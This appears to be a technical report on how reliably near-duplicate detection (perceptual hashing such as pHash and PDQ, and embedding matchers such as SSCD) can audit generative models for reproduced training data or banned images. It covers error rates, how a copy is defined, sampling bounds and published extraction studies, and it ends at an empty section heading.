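# How reliable near-duplicate detection is for auditing the outputs of generative models

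## How near-duplicate detection works and what an audit asks of it

Near-duplicate detection finds items, such as images or passages of text, that are the same apart from small changes. Search engines use it to find other copies of a picture, and social media platforms use it to block new copies of material that moderators have already removed. More recently, researchers, developers and litigants have applied it to generative models, which produce new text or images after training on large collections of existing ones. They compare a model's outputs with a set of known items and flag the pairs that nearly match. A flagged pair may mean that the model has reproduced a photograph or an article from its training data, or that it has produced an image that is illegal to possess. The reliability of such a finding depends on how often the method misses real copies and how often it flags outputs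 that are not copies.

### Why exact comparison fails

The simplest way to check whether two files are the same is to compare their cryptographic hashes, short codes that change completely if anything in the file changes. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a primer from the UK communications regulator, notes that altering a single pixel produces a hash with no similarity to the old one. Cryptographic hashes are therefore very good at confirming that a file hasn't been altered, but they are close to useless for generated images. An image model computes every pixel afresh, so two pictures that look identical to a person will almost never match in every bit.

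A model can reproduce text word for word, but often the copy is inexact. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) print a passage that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced beside the New York Times article it came from, an investigation of the city's taxi trade. The two match for paragraphs. Then the article's "its signature yellow cabs" becomes "its yellow cabs" in the output, an agency that "oversees cabs" becomes one that "oversees medallions", and a paragraph about $855 million in city revenue is missing. A test of whether the two passages are identical would come back negative, though any reader would call one a copy of the other.

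In *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge*, Douze, Tolias and colleagues (2021) describe image similarity as a series of nested categories. The narrowest contains bit-for-bit duplicates. The next adds near-exact duplicates, which differ in ways a person can hardly see, such as compression damage. The third adds edited copies, where someone has cropped a source image, recoloured it or pasted it into a collage. The two widest add separate photographs of the same object, and then pictures of the same kind of object. "Near-duplicate" covers near-exact duplicates and the lighter edits, but not separate photographs of the same object, such as two tourists' pictures of one tower.

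For text, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable test, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the original, divides by the length, and accepts anything under a chosen cut-off as an approximate match. A copy can also be part of a larger output, such as one borrowed paragraph in a long answer. *Approximate Matching*, which Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues wrote for the US standards agency NIST, includes this case in its definition, which covers both objects that resemble each other and one object contained in another.

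### The parts of an audit

Every audit of this kind compares a sample of outputs with a reference set of known items. A matcher scores how alike two items are, and a pair counts as a match if its score reaches a set threshold. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, ran an early and widely copied audit of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator.

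- **Sample:** 9,000 images, which they generated from captions drawn at random from the training data.
- **Reference set:** 12 million of the training images.
- **Matcher:** chiefly SSCD, a neural network built to recognise edited copies of images.
- **Threshold:** a similarity score of 0.5.

About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, scored above the threshold, and the authors saw a significant amount of copying among them.

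That percentage depends on the whole set-up, not just the model. The 12 million reference images made up less than 0.6% of the training data, because the university's computers could not store and search more than two billion images. Stable Diffusion could reproduce Munch's *The Scream*, for instance, but the painting was not among the reference images, so a copy of it would have counted as original. The researchers concluded that their results understate the true amount of copying. But they also thought that prompts taken from training captions might produce more copies than other prompts would, so the figure could be too high or too low for ordinary use.

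*Mimir* (2026), a developer's report on a small language model, describes a text audit with a very different design. In each trial, the model receives 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a source, and its output counts as a match only if the next 64 tokens are identical to the source's continuation. About 136.6 million trials produced 5,562 matches, or 0.0041%. A language model and then a person reviewed the matches and found coherent prose in only 61 of them and expressive prose in one. The review therefore cut the count of worrying outputs by a factor of about 90. Because changing a single word was enough to prevent a match, the audit provides little evidence about the kind of copying in the taxi article.

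### What a matcher measures

One common way to match images is with a perceptual hash, a short code designed to be similar for similar-looking images. The usual measure of closeness is the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which two hashes differ. Ofcom gives a simplified example with 25 bits, one for each square of a five-by-five grid. Each bit depends on whether its square is brighter or darker than the average. If recompressing the picture changed two squares from brighter to darker than the average, or the reverse, the Hamming distance would be 2, and an auditor who accepted distances up to 3 would declare a match.

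The other main approach uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an item, placed so that similar items lie close together. Auditors usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, a score of how closely they point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), each of length 5, this gives 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. A close match has a small Hamming distance but a large cosine similarity.

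Both approaches require the auditor to have the reference set. Outside auditors often don't, because many developers don't release their training data. They can instead submit the output to a reverse search service such as Google's image search or TinEye. The service hashes the image and searches its index of web images for similar ones. According to Ofcom, most such services also use other information, such as the identity of a famous landmark, so the results can include pictures that look nothing like the query.

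A matcher scores how similar two items are, not whether they share an origin or subject. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

### Counting the errors

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, observe that almost all detectors used to find copying in image models compare a score with a threshold, and that the copying rates they yield come with no error bar. To introduce the terms for discussing detection errors, suppose that a model produces 10,000 outputs, exactly 100 of them real copies, and that an auditor runs the same matcher at a strict threshold and at a loose one.

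| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 120 | 395 |
| Real copies among them | 80 | 95 |
| False positives (flagged, but not copies) | 40 | 300 |
| False negatives (real copies missed) | 20 | 5 |
| Recall (share of real copies found) | 80% | 95% |
| Precision (share of flagged outputs that are copies) | 67% | 24% |
| Copying rate the audit would report | 1.2% | 3.95% |

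The true copying rate is 1%. The strict setting's estimate is close to this partly by luck, because its 20 misses offset half of its 40 false alarms. The total can be believable even when a fair number of individual results are wrong, which matters if the audit is meant to identify which works the model copied.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a matcher's performance. At the strict threshold, the matcher classifies about 99.4% of outputs correctly, but one that never flagged anything would still classify about 99% correctly. For this reason, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó call figures like "99.9% accuracy" practically meaningless and prefer precision and recall in *Do You See What I See?* (2021), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology.

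Precision is also much easier to check than recall. One person can review 120 flagged outputs in an afternoon, but to find the 20 missed copies they would have to compare each of the other 9,880 outputs with the whole reference set.

### Two questions an audit can ask

Some audits test whether a model reproduces its training data, a question that court cases have made pressing. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, a growing number of which concern outputs. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics infringed copyright and that the model contained a copy of them, but an English court held that Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a work only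 if the work is easy to extract. If they are right, how often an audit finds copies, and how much effort that takes, could become legal evidence.

Researchers attribute such copies to memorization, meaning that the model has stored enough about a training item to make that item unusually likely as an output. Cooper and Grimmelmann use a stricter definition, under which an item is memorized only if someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial portion of it. Memorization is a property of the model that an auditor can observe through extraction, which means getting the model to output a memorized item.

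Critics have disputed whether a match reveals anything about the model. When the New York Times sued, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had obtained its examples by manipulating the prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by saying that a toothpick also contains the newspaper, if you measure its length precisely enough and decode the digits into English. The analogy seems weak, because in Cowen's case all the information is in the instructions for measuring, whereas a prompt that gives the opening of an article does not contain the hundreds of words that follow. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that those words come from the model. The objection is reasonable when a prompt already supplies most of the text that the audit counts as copied.

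Other audits check whether a model produces banned material, such as images of child sexual abuse or intimate images shared without consent. The reference set is usually a shared list of hashes of known banned items, called a hash list, so the items themselves don't have to be passed around. Online platforms already check user uploads this way, and Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain services use hash matching against intimate image abuse. Generated material of both kinds is also a recognised problem. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*, a law firm's summary of NIST guidance, lists removing such images from training data as a recommended practice, since a model trained on them is more likely to produce more.

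Matching can recognise a banned item that is already on a list, or a slightly altered version of one. Shenkman and colleagues sum up the test as "Have I seen this image, audio, or video before?" A newly generated abuse image that resembles nothing on the list will pass, and changing the threshold cannot fix this. Detecting new banned items takes a classifier, a model trained on examples of a category to predict whether an unfamiliar item belongs to it. Classifiers also make errors. Shenkman and colleagues rate them fairly strong on plain features such as nudity or blood, but weak wherever the answer depends on context. The limit of matching does less harm when an audit looks for copies of training data, because the copied item is already known, at least to whoever holds the data.

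### Tools built for edited files

Most image matchers come from platforms, whose needs differ from an auditor's. Douze and colleagues describe a system at Facebook that checked billions of uploaded images a day, the great majority of which matched nothing. At that scale even a tiny false positive rate produces many false alarms, so they saw no practical choice but to act only on high-confidence matches and accept low recall. Low recall is workable for a platform but not for an auditor measuring how often a model copies, because every missed copy lowers the reported rate. Loosening the threshold creates more work for human reviewers. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* advises that people should check a greater share of the matches when a service sets its hash matching to favour recall.

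The copies in a detection benchmark also differ from those an image model produces. The benchmark that Douze and colleagues built tests whether a detector can tell if a query image is a modified version of any of a million reference images. The modifications include crops, overlays, collages and some face swaps. Each is made by editing the original file, so parts of the original usually survive. An image model doesn't start from the original file. Somepalli and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion combined foregrounds and backgrounds from different training images, and sometimes redrew an object so that it was recognisably the same but didn't match pixel for pixel. When they included the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" in varied prompts, about a fifth of the results contained the same sofa from the training data, with a different picture above it each time.

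Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, argue that existing detectors, though accurate on hand-made edits, overlook this kind of copying, and they built a detector specifically for it. But a high score from that detector doesn't establish how much of an image was reused. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) compares the detector's resemblance rating, from 0 to 5, with a separate measure of how much of an image consists of reused parts. On test pairs with a known overlap of 100%, 50%, 25% and none, the reuse measure gave 0.97, 0.51, 0.27 and 0.02, so it appears to measure reuse accurately. Among generated images with the top resemblance rating of 5, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.93, which means that some reused almost nothing from the original and others nearly everything. A matcher's recall on cropped and recompressed files is therefore a doubtful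 guide to how many of a model's copies it will catch.

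## Deciding what counts as a copy and how many outputs to test

Before choosing a matcher, an auditor has to decide what counts as a copy, which prompts to give the model and how many outputs to collect. In one study of Stable Diffusion, changing the definition of a copy alone changed the result from no copies to copies for almost every prompt.

### Kinds of copy

Exact matching is a workable standard for identifying copied text, but an exact match isn't always worth finding. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the outputs of three language models with all of their training data. When the prompts were natural sentences, most of the outputs that matched in full were short phrases such as "Thank you!". Once the researchers required at least 50 tokens, no more than 0.03% of outputs matched in full.

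A near-exact copy may differ from the original up to a stated limit. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, accept a 50-token passage as near-verbatim if five or fewer token insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn it into the original. For images, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, accept a root-mean-square difference between corresponding pixels of up to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by only about 0.02 on this measure, so their limit allows much larger differences than such compression causes.

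For partial copies, such as a single object in a new scene, the auditor has to set a minimum size as well as a tolerance.

Template copies repeat a layout that many training images share. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni, 2025) traces many of them to print-on-demand shops, whose software lays a customer's design over a stock photograph of a T-shirt, rug or phone case. The web therefore holds many pictures that are identical outside the design area, and a model trained on them can output the stock photograph with a new design on it. In one case, a plain request for a coloured T-shirt produced the face of a real person. Template copies may outnumber near-exact ones. Majhi and Bagchi generated 1,826 images from prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only 39 were pixel-level copies, and most of the copying was of layouts.

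An output can also show a recognisable person, character or style without reproducing any particular picture. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion produced a clearly recognisable Obama, but Nasr and colleagues did not count it as a copy because the nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away, twice their limit. By contrast, the replications that Wang and colleagues' detector found include a full-length picture of the film character Groot, although the matching original shows only his face. An artist's style is even harder for a near-duplicate matcher to measure, since two works in the same style may have no object or layout in common.

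### Degrees of replication

An auditor can grade the degree of copying instead of labeling each output a copy or not. Wang and colleagues did this for D-Rep, a dataset of 40,000 pairs, each with an existing image and one generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained ten people to rate each pair from 0 (no replication) to 5 (total replication). Each person took 4,000 pairs and set aside an average of about 600 as too hard to decide alone. The group voted on those. In the researchers' example, five people choose level 3, three choose level 2 and two choose level 4, so the pair receives a 3.

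From level 0 to level 5, the shares of pairs were 15.92%, 15.90%, 18.09%, 25.54%, 17.61% and 6.94%. An auditor who counted only total replication (level 5) would call 6.94% of the pairs copies. Wang and colleagues count levels 4 and 5, which gives 24.55%. Adding level 3, the most common, would roughly double that figure to 50.09%.

None of these figures is a copying rate for Stable Diffusion, because the researchers selected pairs of images that already had similar descriptions. To find pairs worth grading, they compared 1.8 million prompts from real users with the titles of 12 million images and kept the 40,000 closest matches.

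The choice of levels also affects audits of other models. Wang and colleagues counted levels 4 and 5 as copies and used their detector to compare the outputs of six image generators with the 12 million images. They reported copy rates from 10.91% for SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, to 20.21% for Midjourney. Somepalli and colleagues had found 1.88% for the original Stable Diffusion. The models and matchers differ, but part of the gap probably comes from Wang and colleagues' broader definition, which includes cases like the full-length Groot.

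### Single images or templates

Majhi and Bagchi show that an audit's result can depend heavily on whether the auditor looks for single images or templates. They took 197 prompts that another team had listed as triggering copies in Stable Diffusion 2 and matched each to a training image by caption, which gave 164 distinct images, mostly a flooring company's product photographs. They then generated eight images per prompt, 1,576 in all, and used SSCD to measure how closely each prompt's outputs resembled the matched image. An image passed only if it stood out from matched controls in a statistical test.

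None of the 164 images passed. The typical output scored 0.030 against its supposed original, the image its caption pointed to, which was lower than the 0.058 for controls. Three quarters of the outputs (1,184) scored above 0.5 against some image in the set, but only 40 did so against their supposed original.

This is because the 164 photographs fall into 56 families of near-duplicates, the largest of which has 65 pictures of one room with different floors. The model had learned the room, but when a caption named one of the dozens of floors, the output usually showed a different one. When Majhi and Bagchi compared each prompt's outputs with all the candidate images, 189 of the 197 prompts passed. When they tested family by family, they selected 27 of the 56 families.

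They offer the 189 as a description, without a guaranteed error rate, because their controls came from captions on all sorts of subjects, while most of the candidate images showed floors. An original picture of a floor might also have scored higher than the controls. Still, the typical score was 0.72 and the highest control score was 0.16, so the choice of controls is unlikely to explain much of the result.

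Auditors of text models can miss most of the copied text if they check only whether a model continues the training document it was prompted with, as *Mimir*'s developers did. Barmina and colleagues prompted their models with the first 50 tokens of training documents. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of the outputs reproduced the next 50 tokens of the same document, but 9.0% to 13.6% contained a passage of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the training data.

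### Where the prompts come from

The most direct way to learn how often users receive copies is to sample what they receive. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a court brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 1.2 per million. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the conversations are a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and exclude those of business customers, education customers and customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models.

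The figure comes from a party to the lawsuit, and *Explaining regurgitation* (Rijo, 2026) describes the rate as disputed in court. A count of 24 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 per million, so sample size is a smaller concern than what the sample and the search left out. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing tools that could search ChatGPT's outputs for their work. If deleted logs contained more copying than the rest, a larger sample of the surviving ones would not correct the error. A verbatim count would also miss passages with a few altered words, like GPT-4's version of the taxi article.

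A low rate can still mean many copies. Tobitt (2025) reports in *OpenAI ordered to share 20 million ChatGPT user logs with news publishers* that the sample is less than 0.05% of the logs OpenAI has stored, which puts the total above 40 billion. If the same rate held across all the stored logs, they would contain at least 48,000 verbatim outputs.

Outside auditors rarely have user logs, so they must write or collect their own prompts. To measure how much the type of prompt matters, Barmina and colleagues gave the same models several types and searched the full training data for passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the outputs. The ranges below cover four combinations of model and training data.

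| Prompt | Outputs with a long match | Prompts with a long match in at least one of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| Sentence close to the training data in subject, but absent from it | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| Opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% | – |

Even the everyday sentences produced long matches thousands of times as often as OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. But the two figures measure different things. Barmina and colleagues tested language models that had not yet been trained to be chatbots, and they counted a match with any training text, including Bible passages. They also stress that their sentences are controlled inputs, not a sample of real user prompts. The publishers wanted the ChatGPT logs to look for their own articles.

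### Searching where copies are likely

Many audits of image models have targeted prompts that seem likely to produce copies. Nasr and colleagues designed the best-known early search. They expected a model to memorize the images it had seen most often, so they looked for near-duplicates among Stable Diffusion's 160 million training images and took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated. They generated 500 images from each caption, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical to one another, they treated the group as a suspected copy, because a model seldom produces such similar images when it is generating new ones. They then compared the suspected copies with the training images and confirmed 94 within the 0.15 limit. Inspecting images by eye brought the total to 109.

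The ten-in-500 rule reduced false alarms but favoured images that the model copied often. An image that the model reproduced once in every 100 attempts would appear about five times in 500, usually fewer than the ten required. Yarkoni and colleagues report finding copied images that appeared fewer than ten times, some only once. They compare their search of Stable Diffusion with three earlier ones, including one by Ryan Webster in 2023.

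| Search | Prompts | Images per prompt | Copies reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | 9,000 training captions | 1 | 170 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 350,000 captions of heavily duplicated images | 500 | 109 |
| Webster | 30,000 captions of duplicated images, screened for signs of memorization | 500 | 153 |
| Yarkoni and colleagues | 108 product phrases | about 100 | 67 templates |

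Dividing copies by images generated gives 1.9% for the first search and 0.00006% for the second. The first rate is about 30,000 times the second, although both searches tested the same family of models. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Somepalli and colleagues counted outputs. Nasr and colleagues counted distinct training images, each of which had appeared at least ten times, and Yarkoni and colleagues counted templates, each of which can yield many different pictures.

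Comparisons between models also depend on which prompts are tested. Nasr and colleagues repeated their search on Imagen, a Google model, with only the 1,000 most duplicated captions, and found 23 copies. They describe this rate, 2.3%, as significantly higher than Stable Diffusion's 0.03%, which came from the 350,000 most duplicated captions. But the top 1,000 captions are a more heavily duplicated group than the top 350,000, so some of the difference may come from the prompts. A second test better supports their conclusion that Imagen memorizes more. They extracted three of the 500 Imagen training images that were least like any others, while the same method extracted none of 10,000 such images from Stable Diffusion.

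The narrowest approach is to use only prompts already known to trigger copying. MemBench, a benchmark that Majhi and Bagchi use, contains 3,000 such prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which its creators verified by reverse image search. A collection like this can test whether a matcher recognises a model's copies, or whether a safeguard prevents them. It can't show how common copying is, because its creators chose only prompts that produce copies.

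### Why a targeted rate is not a rate for users

The rate at which users get copies is an average across all types of prompt, weighted by how often people use each type. Suppose a set of trigger prompts produces copies half the time, one user prompt in 100,000 resembles them, and no other prompt produces a copy. An audit using the trigger prompts would give a rate of 50%, but only 0.0005% of user prompts would produce copies. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how common such prompts are in real use, which the developer may be able to measure but an outsider usually can't.

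The targeted rate is not a reliable upper limit, because a model can copy more without targeted prompts. In tests by Barmina and colleagues, OLMo 3, the largest of their models, produced long matches in 41.4% of outputs when it had no prompt, about three times the highest rate for any model given the opening of a training document. Most of the matching text was boilerplate, such as code and coding exercises, so the practical harm may be small. But an auditor who tested only document openings would have missed the higher rate. Yarkoni and colleagues searched a database of prompts that people had entered into Stable Diffusion and found harmless-looking ones that reproduced parts of existing images.

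Targeted prompts establish that a model *can* reproduce an item, which may be all a rights holder needs to show. When copies are rare, targeted prompts also find them with far fewer outputs than random sampling.

### What an audit that finds nothing can show

Finding no copies in a random sample puts a limit on how common they can be. If every output has the same independent chance p of being a copy, the chance that n outputs contain none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper bound:

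p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 10,000 outputs, the bound is about 0.03%. A higher rate would have produced at least one copy more than 95% of the time.

This assumes that the matcher finds every copy. If its recall is r, an output is both a copy and flagged with probability r × p, so the bound becomes 3/(r × n). With 10,000 outputs and a recall of 50%, it rises to about 0.06%. The relevant recall is the matcher's recall on the kind of copy that the model makes. In Majhi and Bagchi's test of Stable Diffusion 2, only 40 of the 1,184 outputs that closely matched some candidate matched the expected one. A check against expected images alone would therefore have had a recall of about 3.4%. At that recall, 10,000 outputs without a match would be consistent with a copying rate of up to 0.9%.

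The outputs must also be independent. Ten outputs from one prompt are less informative than one output from each of ten prompts. In the extreme case, where the prompt alone determines whether the model copies, 10,000 outputs from 1,000 prompts count as only 1,000 observations, and the bound is 0.3%. Barmina and colleagues allow for this by keeping all ten outputs from a prompt together when they estimate their margins of error.

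The bound also applies only to the population that the auditor sampled. Nasr and colleagues failed to extract the 10,000 most unusual training images from Stable Diffusion, but because those images were not a random selection, the result places no limit on copying of the rest.

At the rate OpenAI reports, 1.2 verbatim outputs per million conversations, an audit of 10,000 random conversations would find none about 99 times out of 100. Even with a perfect matcher, showing that the rate is below one per million would take about three million outputs with no match.

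### How many attempts to make for one item

The same arithmetic applies when an auditor wants to know whether a model will reproduce a particular passage or picture. If each attempt reproduces it with probability p, the chance of at least one reproduction in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts. For a passage with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, that is about 30,000 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that it has not appeared.

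An auditor who cares only about items that the model copies routinely needs far fewer attempts. Majhi and Bagchi tested 61 images from MemBench using the median similarity of each image's outputs, which is high only if the model copies the image about half the time or more. An average of 30.7 images passed their test with one output per image and 37.0 with two, and generating more made no further difference. When they instead used the highest similarity among 12 outputs, which can pick up occasional copies, about 46 passed. They caution that these numbers come from one benchmark and one model.

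Nine of the 61 images had at least one output with a similarity above 0.5 but failed the median test. For a typical image in this group, about 7% of outputs were above 0.5. Two attempts at such an image would produce a copy only about 14% of the time, and reaching a 95% chance would take 42.

With an openly released language model, an auditor can calculate the probability of a passage directly instead of waiting for it to appear. Cooper and colleagues did this for Dan Brown's novel *The Da Vinci Code* and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They took overlapping passages from the book, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and computed the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was higher than for any original passage in a Brown novel published after the model was trained. By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of the book.

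Much of that text would never appear in practice. The lowest probability that passed the test was about 10^−21, which corresponds to 3 × 10^21 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues used 100,000 attempts per passage to illustrate a realistic budget, and found that 12.3% of the book could be produced verbatim with 95% probability. They propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the test and can be produced within a realistic budget.

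The definition of a copy matters here too. Allowing up to five token edits raised the reachable share from 12.3% to 18.7%, so an auditor who insisted on verbatim text would miss about a third of what the model could be made to produce. (The memorized share under the looser rule was 51.5%, lower than the verbatim figure, because the researchers could only estimate near-verbatim probabilities from below.)

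The number of attempts is also an imperfect measure of effort. A method that searches systematically for likely continuations recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim, using about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts per passage. The recovered text included 1.8% of the book that random sampling would not have reached in 100,000 attempts.

Results for one book are a poor guide to results for another. Using the same model and method, Cooper and colleagues classed 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* as memorized and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They found effectively no memorization of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data.

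## Comparing images by perceptual hash

Of the methods an auditor can use to match images, perceptual hashing needs the least storage and computation, because it reduces each image to a short code. It rarely misses copies that have only been resized or recompressed, but it often misses cropped or mirrored ones. Nobody seems to have measured how well it detects copies produced by a generative model.

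### How pHash turns an image into bits

One of the most popular hashes is pHash. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, used its 64-bit version to remove duplicates from a training set for image models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the image to greyscale.
2. Shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform (DCT). This rewrites the 1,024 pixel values as 1,024 coefficients, each measuring the strength of one wave pattern of light and dark, from broad shading across the whole picture to fine stripes. Keep only the 8 × 8 block of coefficients for the coarsest patterns.
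4. Compare each of these 64 coefficients with their median. Write 1 if it is higher and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose the hash used only eight coefficients: 41, −12, 7, 3, −5, 18, −20 and 1. Their median is 2, so the hash is 10110100. Someone then saves the picture as a lower-quality JPEG, which lowers the fourth coefficient from 3 to 1 and raises the last from 1 to 3. The median is still 2, but the hash is now 10100101. The two hashes differ in the fourth and eighth bits, so the Hamming distance is 2. Bits tend to flip in pairs like this because half of the coefficients always lie above the median, so if one drops below it, another has to rise above it.

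JPEG compression mostly damages fine detail, which the hash discards, so few bits change. Mirroring changes many more. It reverses the sign of every coefficient whose wave pattern has opposite values on the left and right, which is half of them. The median is usually close to zero, so reversing a coefficient's sign usually flips its bit. A mirrored copy therefore differs from its original in about half of its bits, which is also the average for two unrelated pictures.

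### PDQ and PhotoDNA

Facebook made its own hash, PDQ, public in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits pHash as the inspiration but describes PDQ as a separate algorithm, written from scratch. According to the pkg.go.dev documentation of one open-source version, PDQ smooths the greyscale picture down to 64 × 64 pixels, keeps a 16 × 16 block of coarse coefficients and compares each with the median. The resulting hash has 256 bits, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, gives the same length in its code repository. PDQ also computes a quality score, which helps users set aside pictures too uniform to hash well.

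According to the same documentation, PDQ's specification recommends treating two images as a match if their hashes differ by 31 bits or fewer. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), an early test by Australian police and university researchers, gives the developers' threshold as 30. Distances between good-quality images are nearly always even, so the two thresholds produce nearly the same matches. The hashes of unrelated images differ by 128 bits on average.

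Much less is public about Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the standard tool for recognising known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft licenses it free of charge, mainly to organisations that deal with such material. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared six hashes on a million photographs but left out PhotoDNA because they couldn't readily get access to it. One of the few published tests, *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024), found that the hash withstands lossy compression but is less robust to cropping. More outside tests may follow, since CyberInsider reports that researchers at Ghent University and KU Leuven have built a function that produces identical hashes across large datasets.

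### Copies that hashes miss

Dalins and colleagues ran PDQ on 225,887 images that police had classed as child exploitation material. They altered each image in several ways and measured the distance between the altered copy's hash and the original's. With a threshold of 30, PDQ matched 99.96% of the copies converted to another file format, and nearly 95% of those had exactly the same hash as the original. Thumbnails 256 pixels long almost always matched too, but PDQ would have missed many of those 64 pixels long.

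Other edits gave much worse results. Adding an opaque police logo to one corner, at a quarter of the length of the picture's shorter side, took just over half of the copies past the threshold. Cropping away less than 5% of the picture did the same, and cropping about 20% made the distances close to those between random images. Rotation had a similar effect beyond about five degrees. Dalins and colleagues regard cropping and rotation as attempts to avoid detection. That is less reassuring for an audit of a generative model, because its copies could be off-centre or tilted without anybody trying to hide them.

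McKeown and Buchanan tested gentler edits on 250,000 photographs from Flickr. The table gives the average share of bits that each edit changed. Apple's NeuralHash is a 96-bit hash that uses a neural network in place of the DCT.

| Edit | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging to 150% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Saving as a low-quality JPEG | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Shrinking to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 2.5% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
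| Adding a small watermark | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 16.9% | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Adding a black border | 26.6% | 39.5% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.0% | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| *Unrelated photograph* | 49.0% | 50.0% | 49.7% |

PDQ's recommended limit is 31 bits, or 12% of its hash, and the average cropped or bordered copy far exceeds it. NeuralHash performed best on these edits, which suggests that learned methods handle them better. Some results were much worse than the averages. Enlarging a photograph, one of the mildest edits, changed 46% of PDQ's bits and 47% of pHash's in the worst cases.

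Aubin and colleagues used pHash to remove about 21.6 million duplicates from a collection of web images. But when two versions of a picture differed by a flip, a crop or a new background, their hashes could be as far apart as those of unrelated pictures, so no threshold would reliably separate the two groups. They then used SSCD on the remaining images and removed another 5.22 million. Some of those were not real copies, but many were copies that pHash had missed.

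Scanned documents are also difficult to compare by perceptual hash. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. They argue that hashing would miss many duplicates because two scans of the same page differ in noise and are often slightly skewed or stretched. They also expect it to miss forms with the same layout but different entries, since a hash is supposed to respond to differences in content. So they combined embeddings, local image features and text comparison instead, and found that 35.2% of the pages in the test set had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

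Larson and Leach did not measure how many of these pairs a hash would have found, and their argument about forms seems too strong. pHash ignores fine detail, and a few changed entries on a page may be little more than fine detail. In one of Aubin and colleagues' examples, two images show the same portrait beside different quotations, and their hashes differ in only 4 of 64 bits.

At least one study has tested pHash on scans. To remove duplicate illustrations from nearly a million digitised library books, Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026, *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*) compared three hash lengths on 376 greyscale images, which included 70 groups of near-duplicates.

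| Hash length | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 77% | 44% |
| 256 bits | 81% | 65% |
| 576 bits | 80% | 64% |

The longer hashes did better than the 64-bit one, but going beyond 256 bits brought no further gain. SSCD found 82% of the duplicates in the same images. Mendez and colleagues set each method's threshold to the value that worked best on this sample, so all of these figures are probably a little optimistic.

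### Why published false-positive rates differ so much

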